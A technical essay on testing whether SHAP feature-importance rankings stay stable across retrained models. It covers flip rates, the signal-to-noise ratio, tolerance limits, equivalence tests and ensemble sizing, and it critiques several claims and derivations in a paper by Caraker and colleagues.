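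The result also bears on the theory that boosting favours whichever feature it happens to use first. For two tied features, the simplest form of that theory predicts that D takes only two values, one for each feature that could come first. Fifty values in two tight clumps would fail the Shapiro–Wilk test badly, so most pairs did not follow this pattern. But the figure pools all pairs, so a few highly correlated ones could still have clumps.

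The check has other limits. It covers one dataset and one type of model. In the main experiments, each model had its own test set, and variation between test sets may smooth out the distribution of D. An analyst with five models also cannot repeat the check, because the Shapiro–Wilk test has very little power in such a small sample.

The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that sets some coefficients to exactly zero. When two features carry nearly the same information, it may keep one and drop the other, so that D jumps between a positive and a negative value. Caraker and colleagues assume that it always keeps exactly one feature from a correlated group. That is too strong, since with a light penalty it can keep both, but the two-valued case is a useful test of the methods. (The lasso's solution normally depends only on the data and the penalty, so the variation has to come from new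 data samples and not from seeds.)

Suppose the lasso picks either feature with equal probability and gives it the same attribution each time. With five models, Z reaches the cutoff only if all five pick the same feature, which happens 6.25% of the time. The t correction makes no difference, because the standard deviation is then zero and Z is infinite. With ten models, an eight-to-two split gives a Z of 2.25, which is above the cutoff of 1.96 but below the t cutoff. The type I error is therefore 10.9% with the cutoff of 1.96 and 2.1% with the t cutoff. The sign test is the natural choice for data of this kind, because the signs contain all the information.

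Lopsided distributions are a bigger problem. Caraker and colleagues warn that in deep networks whose starting weights vary a lot, a few seeds can produce extreme attributions. Suppose A leads by about 1 unit in 90% of models and B leads by about 9 units in the other 10%, so the mean gap is zero. Five models have a 59% chance of including none of the extreme seeds. When that happens, all the differences are close to 1, the standard deviation is tiny, and Z is enormous. The t-test fails in the same way, though with 25 models its type I error falls to about 7%. Because A ranks higher in 90% of retrainings, it would still be correct to conclude that A usually ranks higher, but wrong to conclude that its mean attribution is higher.

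An extreme seed that does appear in the sample has the opposite effect. If the third difference in the running example were 0.50 instead of 0.10, that model would support A more strongly, but the test would be further from detecting a gap. The average would rise from 0.05 to 0.13, but the standard deviation would rise by more, so Z would fall from 2.57 to 1.39. The sign-flip p-value would stay at 0.125.

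The analyst can also summarise D with a statistic that is less sensitive to extreme values. Caraker and colleagues recommend the mean for ordinary use and the median when the attributions have heavy tails. For normal data, they calculate that the median needs 57% more models than the mean for the same precision, and that a 10% trimmed mean, which discards the top and bottom tenth of the values, needs 3.5% more. The standard formula gives about 6% for the trimmed mean, which is still a small increase. With five models, a tenth is less than one value, so nothing is trimmed. The median and the trimmed mean need their own standard errors. When D is lopsided, they also estimate something other than the mean gap, so the analyst should choose a statistic before looking at the results.

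### When the average describes no model

An average over thousands of models can be precise but still describe them poorly if the models fall into groups. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) trained 10,000 logistic regression models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, one for each combination of 100 data splits and 100 strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in mean accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they relied on different genes. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes for the strongly regularised models in 73 of the 100 splits, but it was never in the top 50 for the weakly regularised models.

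Bensmail then simulated 50 practitioners who each averaged the attributions over a range of regularisation strengths and reported the top 50 genes. In 43 cases, the list combined the genes of both kinds of model more fully than any model that practitioner had trained did. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 lists.

An earlier version of Bensmail's paper described this in terms of separate clusters. It introduced EvoXplain, which trains a model many times, computes the mean absolute SHAP values of each trained model, and searches for clusters among them. For logistic regression on the breast cancer data, with varying regularisation, EvoXplain found two clusters in each of ten splits. The average of all the attributions fell between the clusters, where there were few individual attributions.

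But the evidence for separate clusters was weak. EvoXplain accepts two clusters if the silhouette score, a measure of separation with a maximum of 1, is at least 0.25. Even points spread evenly along a line, with no clusters, score about 0.63 when split in half. The earlier version also reported that both clusters contained models from the full range of regularisation strengths. That is hard to reconcile with its method, because once the data are fixed, the strength alone determines the model, and a small change in strength changes the model only slightly. The October 2026 version describes a continuous path from one kind of explanation to the other, where position depends on regularisation strength.

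A test on D has the same problem whether the models form clusters or a path. Suppose D is about 0.10 in strongly regularised models and −0.06 in weakly regularised ones. If an analyst trains equal numbers of each, the mean gap is 0.02, and with enough models the test will detect it, although no model has a difference near 0.02. With three quarters strongly regularised models the gap is 0.06, and with one quarter it is −0.02. The analyst's choice of settings therefore determines which feature has the higher average attribution. Bensmail found a strong dependence of this kind in the gene lists. Across 350 simulated practitioners, the centre of each practitioner's range of regularisation strengths had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the strength of the model that best matched the averaged list.

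Repeated settings can also inflate M. In the EvoXplain experiments, the 1,000 logistic regression runs per split cycled through a fixed list of regularisation strengths. The fitting algorithm was deterministic, so runs on the same split with the same strength produced identical models. A Z-test that counted all 1,000 as independent would give a standard error that is far too small.

The danger is smaller when only the seed varies. EvoXplain found a single cluster in every split when the regularisation strength was fixed, but this was inevitable because the algorithm is deterministic. More usefully, boosted tree models trained on the tumour data with different seeds concentrated on one explanation. Among deep networks, however, most agreed on the direction of their attributions but a minority reversed it. An exact reversal would cancel out in an average of signed attributions, but it would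 leave mean absolute SHAP values, and therefore D, unchanged.

A plot of the individual values of D, coloured by any setting that varied, often reveals groups that the average hides. If the settings matter, the analyst can run a separate test for each one, using new data samples if the algorithm is deterministic, and report whether the two features change order between settings.

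## What a test result says about reversals and ties

The Z-test and the t-test concern the mean gap, and two other questions about a feature ranking need their own tests. Readers often want to know whether the next retrained model would put the two features in the same order, which depends on the flip rate. Others want to know whether they can treat the two features as tied.

### From the signal-to-noise ratio to the flip rate

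Suppose D follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and μ is positive, so A is ahead on average. A retrained model reverses the order when D is below zero. Zero lies μ/σ standard deviations below the mean, and μ/σ is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), so

flip rate = P(D < 0) = Φ(−SNR),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

This formula doesn't include the number of models, M, but Z equals the estimated SNR times √M, so Z tends to grow as the analyst trains more models. If the mean gap isn't exactly zero, Z eventually passes any cutoff, while the flip rate stays the same.

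| SNR | Flip rate | Typical Z, 5 models | Typical Z, 25 models | Typical Z, 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 44% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 31% | 1.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 1.00 | 16% | 2.2 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.28 | 10% | 2.9 | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| 1.96 | 2.5% | 4.4 | 9.8 | 19.6 |

The first row describes a real pair, largest perimeter and largest area in the breast cancer models of Caraker and colleagues. Their mean attributions were 0.940 and 0.901, with an SNR of about 0.15. The formula gives a flip rate of 44%, close to the observed 45% to 48%. With 1,000 models, Z would be about 4.7, which is significant by any usual standard, but the two features would still swap places in 44% of retrainings.

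In the running example, the estimated SNR of 1.15 implies a flip rate of about 13%. One of the five models reversed the order, which is consistent with that rate but also with many others.

### Why a Z of 1.96 does not mean a flip rate of 2.5%

Caraker and colleagues present the Z-test in a three-part theorem. The first two parts give the relations above, with error terms. Part III turns them into a rule. If Z is at least 1.96, the ranking is "stable for this pair", and the flip rate is at most 2.5% plus a correction that shrinks in proportion to 1/√M.

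Their proof substitutes the threshold into the formula from Part II, flip rate ≈ Φ(−Z/√M), but this gives a different answer. With five models, a Z of 1.96 means an estimated SNR of 0.88 and a flip rate of 19%. With 25 models the flip rate is 35%, and with 50 it is 39%. The rate rises with M because a gap that is barely significant even with many models must be small compared with the spread of D. The substitution gives 2.5% only when M is 1, and one model isn't enough to estimate a standard deviation.

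A flip rate of 2.5% requires an SNR of 1.96, which corresponds to a Z of about 4.4 with five models, 9.8 with 25 and 13.9 with 50.

The correction term doesn't fix the rule, because it shrinks as M grows while the flip rate implied by a Z of 1.96 rises towards 50%. The perimeter and area pair is a counterexample. With enough models, its Z is almost certain to exceed 1.96 and the correction is close to zero, so Part III puts its flip rate near 2.5%, but the actual rate is about 44%. For a Z below 1.96, Part III gives a flip rate of at least Φ(−1.96/√M), which is correct as an estimate. Together, the two halves of Part III imply that with 25 models the flip rate drops from 35% to 2.5% as Z moves from 1.95 to 1.97.

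The 2.5% figure applies to the consensus ranking, which sorts features by their attributions averaged over M models, and not to the ranking from a single retrained model. The average of D over M models has a standard deviation of σ/√M, so the chance that it has the wrong sign is Φ(−SNR × √M), or roughly Φ(−Z), which is 2.5% at a Z of 1.96. Even for the consensus, this figure is too low because it treats the estimated SNR as exact. If we allow for the error in that estimate and know nothing else about the gap, the chance that a second set of M models would give the opposite consensus order is about 8%.

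In the synthetic credit data, credit score and years of employment swapped places in 3 of 25 models, a flip rate of 12%, which Caraker and colleagues count as unstable. If the differences between the two attributions are normally distributed, that flip rate corresponds to a Z of about 5.9, three times the cutoff for calling the pair stable. Their suggested wording for model documentation repeats the mistake of equating a stable ranking with a Z above 1.96. A company that used that wording after training 25 models could describe an order as stable when a third of retrainings would reverse it.

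A Z that is large compared with √M indicates a low flip rate. For age and length of credit history in the real lending data, Z was above 36. Even if that Z came from 50 models, the SNR would be above 5, and reversals would be extremely rare.

Caraker and colleagues verified many of their theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They class the characterisation of the Z-test as "empirical", so they did not verify Part III in Lean.

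### How much the formula depends on normal differences

Part I of the theorem adds an error term to Φ(−SNR) for differences that are not normal, and bounds it using the Berry–Esseen theorem. For an average of n values, the Berry–Esseen bound is Cβ/√n, where C is a constant and β is the average of |D − μ|³ divided by σ³. The flip rate concerns one retrained model, so n is 1 and training more models doesn't reduce the bound.

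*On the absolute constants in the Berry–Esseen type inequalities* (Shevtsova, 2011) gives the constant 0.4748 and notes that β is never below 1. The bound is therefore at least 0.47. Since a flip rate lies between 0 and 0.5, an error of up to 0.47 rules out almost no values.

For an exactly normal D, β is about 1.6 and the bound is 0.76, although the true error is zero. That is weaker than an older result quoted by Shevtsova, which doesn't require knowing β and puts any distribution within 0.541 of the normal distribution with the same mean and variance. A better constant would not help much. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) gives 0.3704 as the best constant for a single draw, and the bound for a normal D would still be 0.59. No constant below 0.34 is possible, because a D that takes two values equally often differs from the normal distribution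 by that much.

Caraker and colleagues call the bound a "completeness guarantee", but the support for the formula is empirical. They found that D was close to normal for most pairs of features in boosted tree models, and that the formula predicted observed flip rates well at an SNR of 0.5 or more.

Cantelli's inequality guarantees that the flip rate is at most 1/(1 + SNR²) for any distribution. This bound is much weaker than the formula that assumes a normal distribution. An SNR of 1.96 guarantees only a flip rate below 21%, and guaranteeing a rate of at most 10% requires an SNR of 3.

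The formula can be badly wrong when the distribution is lopsided. In the earlier example, A leads by about 1 unit in 90% of models and B leads by about 9 units in the rest, so the SNR is zero. The formula gives a flip rate of 50%, but the true rate is 10%. Differences that take only two values can cause smaller errors. If a lasso picks A in 80% of retrainings and B in the others, and gives the chosen feature the same attribution each time, the SNR is 0.75 and the formula gives 23% instead of 20%.

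### Counting reversals

The simplest way to test the flip rate is to count how many models reverse the order. The analyst then tries to reject the null hypothesis that the flip rate is at least some limit, such as 10%.

If the flip rate is q, the chance that M models contain no reversal is (1 − q)^M. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/M). Five models without a reversal therefore lower the bound only to 45%, and 25 lower it to 11%. Getting the bound below 10% takes 29 such models, below 5% takes 59, and below 1% takes 299.

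These figures assume that the analyst named the expected leader in advance, for example from a published ranking. If the leader is whichever feature came out ahead, the calculation must also include the chance that all the models agree on the less common order. Five models all agree 6.25% of the time even when the two orders are equally likely, so five models then give no bound below 50%. With ten or more models, including this chance makes almost no difference.

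In the synthetic credit data, income and credit score never swapped places in 25 models. By this calculation, their flip rate could still be as high as 11%, slightly above the 10% threshold for an unstable pair. A single reversal in 25 models would have raised the bound to 18%. In the running example, with one reversal in five, the bound is 66%, so B could still be the feature that usually ranks higher.

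Counts also miss many unstable pairs. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 datasets, training 20 models on each, and called a pair unstable if at least three models reversed its order. They calculate that this rule flags only 32% of pairs with a true flip rate of 10% and 79% of pairs with a rate of 20%, so a pair the survey did not flag may well be unstable. (They also give the survey's power at the 10% threshold as about 60%, but in their own calculation that figure corresponds to a flip rate of 15%.)

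### Using the size of the differences

If D is normal, the sizes of the differences carry information that isn't in the count. A flip rate below 10% is then equivalent to an SNR above 1.28. The estimated SNR has to be well above 1.28 to show that the flip rate is below 10%, because both the average and the standard deviation come from a small sample.

Engineers face the same problem when they need to show that nearly all of a factory's output meets a minimum standard, and they solve it with tolerance limits. As Young (2017) explains in *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package*, a one-sided lower tolerance limit is a value calculated from a sample so that, with a chosen confidence, at least a proportion P of the population lies above it. For normal data with 95% confidence, the limit is D̄ − k × s, where

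k = t(0.95; M − 1, √M × z_P) / √M.

Here z_P is the normal quantile for P, which is 1.28 when P is 90%. The numerator is the 95% quantile of the noncentral t distribution, which describes the t statistic when the true mean is not zero. This distribution has M − 1 degrees of freedom, and √M × z_P sets how far it is shifted from zero.

If the limit for P = 90% is above zero, we can be 95% confident that at least 90% of retrained models rank A first. The limit is above zero exactly when the estimated SNR is greater than k. For five models, the table in GlobalSpec's *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* gives a k of 3.407, and for 25 models the formula gives 1.84.

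| Models, M | Flip rate implied by Z = 1.96 | 95% upper bound if no model reverses | Estimated SNR needed to show a flip rate below 10% | The same requirement as a Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 45% | 3.41 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 27% | 26% | 2.36 | 7.4 |
| 25 | 35% | 11% | 1.84 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 39% | 6% | 1.65 | 11.6 |

The running example, with an estimated SNR of 1.15, is far from meeting this requirement. With the same average gap, the standard deviation would have to fall from 0.044 to below 0.015. The best estimate of the flip rate is 13%, but with only five models, solving the formula for this rate gives a 95% upper bound of about 45%, again assuming that the analyst expected A to lead.

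Unlike a count, the tolerance method can show a flip rate below 10% with only five models, but it assumes that the tail of the distribution is normal, which five values can't confirm. In the lopsided example, the five models would usually include no extreme seed. The estimated SNR would then be very large, and an analyst could conclude that the flip rate is below 1% when it is really 10%. With 30 or more models, I would rely on the count and use the tolerance method as a check. With fewer, a conclusion from the tolerance method should come with a statement that it assumes normal differences.

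### Why a non-significant result is not a tie

Caraker and colleagues also propose an adaptive procedure that trains ten models for pairs flagged by an initial screen. If a pair's Z is below 1.96, the analyst treats the pair as "confirmed unstable" and reports the two features as tied.

The first of these conclusions is reasonable if D is normal. The tolerance calculation also works in the other direction, and with ten models a Z below about 2.25 gives 95% confidence that the flip rate is above 10%. (With five models, Z would have to be below about 1.16, so a cutoff of 1.96 is too high for that conclusion.)

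But two features can have an unstable order without being tied. Suppose the SNR is 0.5, so that A ranks higher in 69% of retrained models. With ten models, Z falls below 1.96 about six times in ten, and the analyst would then report a tie between two features whose average attributions differ. Caraker and colleagues suggest telling a regulator that tied features are "statistically indistinguishable in their contribution to the model", but the analyst knows only that ten models were not enough to distinguish them.

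The same mistake is common in psychology. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) cites a finding that about 38% of articles with non-significant results in one leading journal accepted the null hypothesis. For feature rankings, this mistake gives analysts an incentive to train fewer models, because they can then report more ties.

### Testing for equivalence

An analyst can show that the mean gap is smaller than a margin below which it wouldn't matter, but no test can show that it is exactly zero. The usual method, the two one-sided tests procedure, comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

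Call the margin δ. The procedure reverses the usual roles, so that the null hypotheses are now that the gap is large:

1. The mean gap is −δ or lower, meaning B leads by at least the margin.
2. The mean gap is δ or higher, meaning A leads by at least the margin.

The analyst tests the hypothesis that the true gap is −δ or lower with t = (D̄ + δ)/(s/√M), and the hypothesis that it is δ or higher with t = (D̄ − δ)/(s/√M). Each test is at the 5% level, and the analyst declares the features equivalent only if both reject. The true gap can't be beyond both margins at once, so running two tests doesn't double the error rate. Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the mean gap lies between −δ and δ gives the same result. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

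In the running example, the standard error is 0.0195 and the one-sided t cutoff for five models is 2.132, so the 90% interval runs from 0.008 to 0.092. The analyst can declare a tie only with a margin above 0.092. With a margin of 0.10, the larger of the two p-values is 0.031, but that margin is about a quarter of feature A's average attribution, which few people would call negligible. With a margin of 0.04, the larger p-value is 0.68.

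Lakens points out that the ordinary test and the equivalence test together have four possible outcomes. They can show a difference but not equivalence, equivalence but not a difference, both, or neither. They would show both if, for example, 1,000 models gave an average gap of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.044. Z would be about 14, and the 90% interval would run from 0.018 to 0.022, well inside a margin of 0.04, so A would be ahead on average, but by too little to matter. When neither test rejects, as in the running example for any margin up to 0.092, the correct report is that the data don't settle the question.

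Choosing the margin is hard. Lakens recommends basing it on theory or on costs and benefits where possible, and fixing it before seeing the data. Otherwise, an analyst could choose 0.093 to fit the interval in the example.

One approach is to set the margin in the units of the attribution. If the model's SHAP values are in log-odds, a gap of 0.04 is a difference of about 4% in the odds, and a domain expert can judge whether that is negligible. Lakens mentions that drug regulators often treat differences of up to 20% as clinically irrelevant. A margin of 20% of the two features' average attribution would be about 0.08 here, which is still too small to declare a tie.

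The other approach is to set the margin as an SNR, which links it to the flip rate. If D is normal, an SNR below 0.25 means a flip rate above 40%, so a margin of 0.25 standard deviations treats features as tied when their order after retraining is close to random. The margin is wider for noisier pairs, so a large average gap can count as a tie if the attributions vary a lot. This makes sense if "tied" means that the order is unpredictable, but not if it means that the features contribute about equally.

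Narrow margins require many models. By the approximation Lakens gives, showing equivalence within 0.25 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 137 models, even if the true gap is zero. With five models, the 90% interval extends 0.95 sample standard deviations on each side of the average. Even if the average were exactly zero, the analyst could declare a tie only with a margin at least that wide, which would include pairs with a flip rate of just 17%.

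When there is no better basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study has the resources to detect. This suits experiments where participants are scarce, but it works less well for retraining because an analyst could widen the margin by training fewer models.

### Matching the test to the claim

The table shows each test applied to the five models in the running example. Five models are too few to establish any of these claims, except equivalence with a very wide margin.

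| Claim | Null hypothesis to reject | Test | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has the higher attribution on average | Mean gap is zero | Paired t-test | p = 0.062 |
| A ranks higher in most retrained models | Both orders are equally likely | Sign test | p = 0.375 |
| Fewer than 10% of retrained models reverse the order | Flip rate is at least 10% | Count of reversals | p = 0.92; upper bound 66% |
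| The same, assuming D is normal | Flip rate is at least 10% | One-sided tolerance limit | SNR is 1.15, but the test needs 3.41 |
| More than 10% of retrained models reverse the order | Flip rate is at most 10% | Count of reversals | p = 0.41 |
| The average attributions are practically equal | Mean gap is at least as large as the margin, in either direction | Two one-sided t-tests | Holds only for margins above 0.092 |

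## Choosing the number of models

The number of models an analyst needs depends on what the models are for. Ranking two features correctly by their average attributions takes about 2.7/SNR² models, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. A significance test with a good chance of detecting the gap takes about 7.8/SNR² models. Using more models does not change how often individual retrained models reverse the order, because that rate depends on the SNR.

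### Getting the averages in the right order

If D is normal, the chance that the consensus ranking of M models puts two features in the wrong order is Φ(−SNR × √M), as the previous section explained. To keep that chance at 5% or less, SNR × √M must be at least 1.645, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. Rearranging gives

M ≥ 1.645²/SNR² = 2.71/SNR².

Caraker and colleagues derive this formula and recommend it for deciding how many models to train. They call the 5% a flip rate, but it is the chance that the consensus order is wrong. If two teams each trained this many models, their consensus rankings would disagree about the pair 9.5% of the time. Each team would need to train 3.8/SNR² models to reduce the disagreement to 5%.

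The formula assumes that the average of D is roughly normal, which is usually reasonable with dozens of models. Without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, Cantelli's inequality guarantees an error rate of at most 5% only with 19/SNR² models. Caraker and colleagues also argue that no other unbiased method could use fewer than 2.71/SNR² models. That is true if D is normal, but other methods need fewer models for some heavy-tailed distributions. If D follows a Laplace distribution, for example, the median needs only about half as many models as the mean.

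### Detecting the gap with a test

A consensus ranking puts one feature first even when the two are tied, so the order alone is not evidence of a gap. With a reasonable number of models, Z is roughly normal with mean SNR × √M and standard deviation 1. For Z to pass the cutoff of 1.96 in 80% of experiments, its mean must be 0.84 higher than that, which gives

M ≥ (1.96 + 0.84)²/SNR² = 7.85/SNR².

Caraker and colleagues use a lower standard, a power of two thirds, which takes 5.7/SNR² models. The table compares these targets.

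| SNR | Flip rate of single models | Consensus order right with 95% probability | Z-test with two-thirds power | Z-test with 80% power | t-test with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 11 | 23 | 32 | 34 |
| 0.35 | 36% | 23 | 47 | 65 | 67 |
| 0.15 | 44% | 121 | 254 | 349 | 351 |

The last column allows for error in the estimated standard deviation. This adds about two models to every row, which only matters when M is small. The consensus column doesn't need this correction because sorting two averages doesn't involve a standard deviation.

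If an analyst trains 2.71/SNR² models, the consensus order will be right 95% of the time, but the Z-test will have a power of only 38%, so it will fail to confirm the order about six times in ten.

Training more models gives a better estimate of the flip rate in the second column, but doesn't change the rate itself. It also helps a company that publishes the consensus ranking, but not one that publishes the ranking from the model it has just deployed.

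All these numbers assume independent models. If the models come from overlapping 80% samples of one dataset and the claim concerns new data, the corrected statistic from the section on obtaining attributions can't exceed twice the estimated SNR. For a pair with an SNR of 0.5, the statistic would then typically stay near 1 however many models were trained.

### Why a cleverer test would not help much

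Caraker and colleagues prove that any procedure needs a number of trainings proportional to 1/SNR². They consider a procedure that must tell a mean gap of zero from a gap of at least some minimum size, and may be wrong at most a third of the time in either case. It needs at least 1/(8 × SNR²) models, where the SNR is that of the minimum gap. The proof uses a two-point argument from the statistician Lucien Le Cam:

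1. Imagine two training procedures. In one, D is normal with mean zero. In the other, D has the same standard deviation but its mean equals the minimum gap. The analyst sees M values of D and must decide which procedure produced them.
2. The total variation distance between the two procedures is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. One such event is that the analyst reports a gap. If the analyst is wrong at most a third of the time, this event has a probability of at most 1/3 under the first procedure and at least 2/3 under the second. The distance must therefore be at least 1/3.
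3. Pinsker's inequality limits the distance in terms of another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up over independent models. Each model contributes SNR²/2, so the distance after M models is at most SNR × √M/2.
4. For the distance to reach 1/3, M must be at least 4/(9 × SNR²).

The argument gives a constant of 4/9, which is stronger than the theorem's 1/8. Caraker and colleagues take 1/8 from a 2009 textbook by Alexandre Tsybakov and attribute it to a "slightly tighter analysis", although a tighter analysis would give a larger constant. Their Lean code defines the constant as 1/8 and does not derive it.

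In practice, the lower bound of 1/(8 SNR²) rules out almost nothing, since it requires only six models at an SNR of 0.15 and one at 0.5. For normal differences with a known standard deviation, the exact minimum for the same error rates is 0.74/SNR² if the analyst knows which feature would be ahead, and 1.88/SNR² if not. At an SNR of 0.15, the second figure is 84 models. The Z-test needs about three times as many, 5.7/SNR², but only because it limits the type I error to 5% instead of a third. No other test of normal differences could therefore need many fewer models at the same error rates, and halving the SNR quadruples the number needed.

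The repository also lists a lower bound based on Chebyshev's inequality, which the paper gives as 12/SNR². The inequality shows that 12/SNR² models are enough to keep the error rates at or below one third, whatever the distribution of D. This number can't be a minimum, because the Z-test needs only 5.7/SNR² models, even with a stricter type I error rate.

Caraker and colleagues conclude that the theorem applies even to methods based on gradients or the curvature of the loss. But the proof assumes that the analyst learns only one number, D, from each model. A trained model contains much more information, and so does the training code. For example, an analyst who sees that XGBoost runs without subsampling knows, without retraining, that a new seed will give the same ranking.

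### The hardest pair in the breast cancer data

The largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei have an SNR of about 0.15, so the 2.71 formula gives about 120 models. Caraker and colleagues measured how often the consensus order of this pair flipped when they averaged over different numbers of models, all drawn from one set of 50. The last three columns are calculations for normally distributed differences with an SNR of 0.15.

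| Models averaged | Reported flip rate | Chance of the wrong order | Chance that two independent averages disagree | Chance that two averages from the same 50 models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 46.6% | 42% | 49% | 49% |
| 5 | 43.8% | 37% | 47% | 46% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 32% | 43% | 42% |
| 25 | 29.8% | 23% | 35% | 25% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 14% | 25% | 0% |

The reported reversal rate of zero at M = 50 is almost certainly an artefact. Only 50 models existed, so every average of 50 contained the same models and gave the same order. Fresh sets of 50 would have given the wrong order about 14% of the time. Drawing from the 50 with replacement would also have produced some reversals, so the zero suggests that the same set was averaged each time.

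The paper does not explain how the averages were formed or which definition of the flip rate it uses. The reported rates for 5, 10 and 25 models are well above the chance that one average gives the wrong order, and closer to the chance that two averages disagree. If the rates do measure disagreement, the one for 25 models is probably too low, because two random selections of 25 from the same 50 models share half their models on average.

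Caraker and colleagues treat an error of zero with 50 models as consistent with their formula and say that the models' consensus settles on the true order. But if a 5% error requires 120 models, an error of zero with 50 would contradict the formula. Their Z-test would not confirm the order either, because with 50 models and an SNR of 0.15, Z is about 1.06 and the p-value is 0.29.

The estimate of 120 models is very uncertain. An SNR of 0.15 estimated from 50 models is compatible with a true value anywhere between zero and about 0.43. At 0.43 the formula gives 15 models, and at zero no number is enough. Caraker and colleagues recommend a pilot of five models, which gives a much less precise estimate.

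They also checked the formula on other pairs by resampling the 50 models 200 times. For every pair with an SNR of at least 0.35, the consensus of 25 models flipped at most 3% of the time. This agrees with the formula, which gives 4% at an SNR of 0.35 and less above it. They computed both the SNR and the flip rate from the same 50 models, so the check supports the normal approximation but doesn't show that new models would behave the same way.

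### Whether 25 models are enough

For pairs that an initial check flags as unstable, Caraker and colleagues recommend a consensus of at least 25 models, which they say brings the flip rate below 1%. By the 2.71 formula, 25 models give the right consensus order with 95% probability if the SNR is at least 0.33, which corresponds to a single-model flip rate of 37% or less. For 99% probability, the SNR must be at least 0.47. A t-test on 25 models has 80% power only if the SNR is at least 0.58.

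Many pairs meet these conditions, but flagged pairs are the least likely to. Caraker and colleagues estimated a signal-to-noise ratio below 0.5 for 674 of 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets.

The claim of a flip rate below 1% comes from synthetic data with groups of correlated features. The text cites a figure for it, but the figure's caption instead describes the coefficient of variation of the attributions falling towards 1%. A low coefficient of variation means that each feature's average attribution is precise, but two precise averages can still be too close to order. If two features are exactly tied, two independent consensus rankings disagree on their order half the time, however many models they use.

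Other results in the same paper contradict the claim:

- On a second set of synthetic data, the consensus of 25 models had flip rates of 3.8%, 3.1% and 3.7% at correlations of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
- In Taiwanese credit card data, the bill amounts for two consecutive months still had a flip rate of 16%. If that is the chance of a wrong order, the SNR is about 0.2 and the pair needs about 70 models.
- On the breast cancer data, the highest flip rate of any pair was 48%, whether the models came from XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost.

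The flip rates in the synthetic comparison are averages over pairs that differ widely. At a correlation of 0.9, single models had a flip rate of 18.7%. If every pair had that rate, the consensus of 25 models would almost never flip, but it still flipped 3.7% of the time. Most of those flips must come from a few nearly tied pairs. For example, three of the 20 pairs flipping a quarter of the time would produce about this rate if the others never flipped.

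In the German credit data, the flip rate for job type and telephone ownership fell from 40% with single models to 0% with a consensus of 25, which seems to support the recommendation. But a single-model flip rate of 40% implies that a consensus of 25 would be wrong about 10% of the time. If Caraker and colleagues trained only 25 models, the flip rate was zero for the same reason as at M = 50, because there was no second consensus ranking to compare with the first.

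Earlier work also found that averaging helps, but it didn't show that any particular number of models is enough. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) compared attributions for a case from the German credit data and found that ensembles of 15 models agreed much better than single models did. It reports that attribution similarity rose linearly with ensemble size. This can't continue indefinitely, because similarity has a maximum. Even when overall similarity is high, the order of two features with close attributions can still change from one ensemble to another.

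### What the models cost

Training hundreds of boosted-tree models is practical on small datasets. Caraker and colleagues ran their 50-model breast cancer experiment in under ten minutes on one core of an Apple processor. A synthetic experiment with 500 features and 20 models took 148 seconds. At that rate, the 351 models in the last row of the first table would take about 43 minutes.

For large neural networks, computing the explanations can be enough to make this impossible. At the 24 hours per model that Hwang and colleagues reported, explaining 25 models would take 25 days, and explaining 351 would take nearly a year. It is then worth reducing the noise in D before training more models, for example by explaining more cases or using more background data. Because M is proportional to the variance of D, reducing the standard deviation by 30% without changing the mean gap about halves the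 number of models needed.

Adding seeds also leaves some disagreements between types of model unresolved. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* averaged each model type's rankings over its seeds, then compared the types. On average, two types shared only 44% of the features that appeared in either one's top five, although their accuracies differed by less than four percentage points. An analyst with a fixed budget who wants to make a claim about the data may learn more from a second type of model than from another hundred seeds.

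A sensible way to choose M is to decide in advance on the smallest SNR worth resolving. At an SNR of 0.25, single models reverse the order 40% of the time, so few readers would need to resolve a smaller one. Getting the consensus order right with 95% probability at that SNR takes 44 models, and a t-test with 80% power takes 128. Showing that two tied features are equivalent within the same margin takes 137. With about 140 models, an analyst therefore has a good chance of detecting a gap of that size or, if the features are tied, of showing that any gap is smaller.

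## Why small pilot ensembles mislead, and how to add models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training a pilot ensemble of five models, using it to estimate the mean gap and the standard deviation of D, and putting both into the formula 2.71/SNR² to get the total number of models. Five models are too few for this, and the resulting total is often far too low. For tied features, which no number of models can separate, the formula still usually gives a modest total. It is safer to choose the smallest gap that matters before seeing any data and use the pilot only to estimate the standard deviation. Another option is to add models in planned batches, with a stricter cutoff at each one.

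### What five models reveal about the gap and the noise

If D is normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for its variance runs from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate from five models. In the running example, the estimated standard deviation is 0.044, with an interval from 0.026 to 0.125. The number of models needed is proportional to the variance, so uncertainty in the variance alone gives a 23-fold range for that number.

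The error in the estimated gap can be even larger. If the true signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 0.35, the average of five values of D from a pilot has the wrong sign, and so ranks the wrong feature higher, with probability Φ(−0.35 × √5), or about 22%.

The formula combines both errors. With five models, Z = |D̄| × √5/s, so the recommended number of models is

2.71 × s²/D̄² = 13.55/Z².

The recommended number of models therefore depends only on the pilot's Z. It is five or fewer whenever Z is at least 1.65, so the recommendation is in effect a significance test with a cutoff even lower than 1.96.

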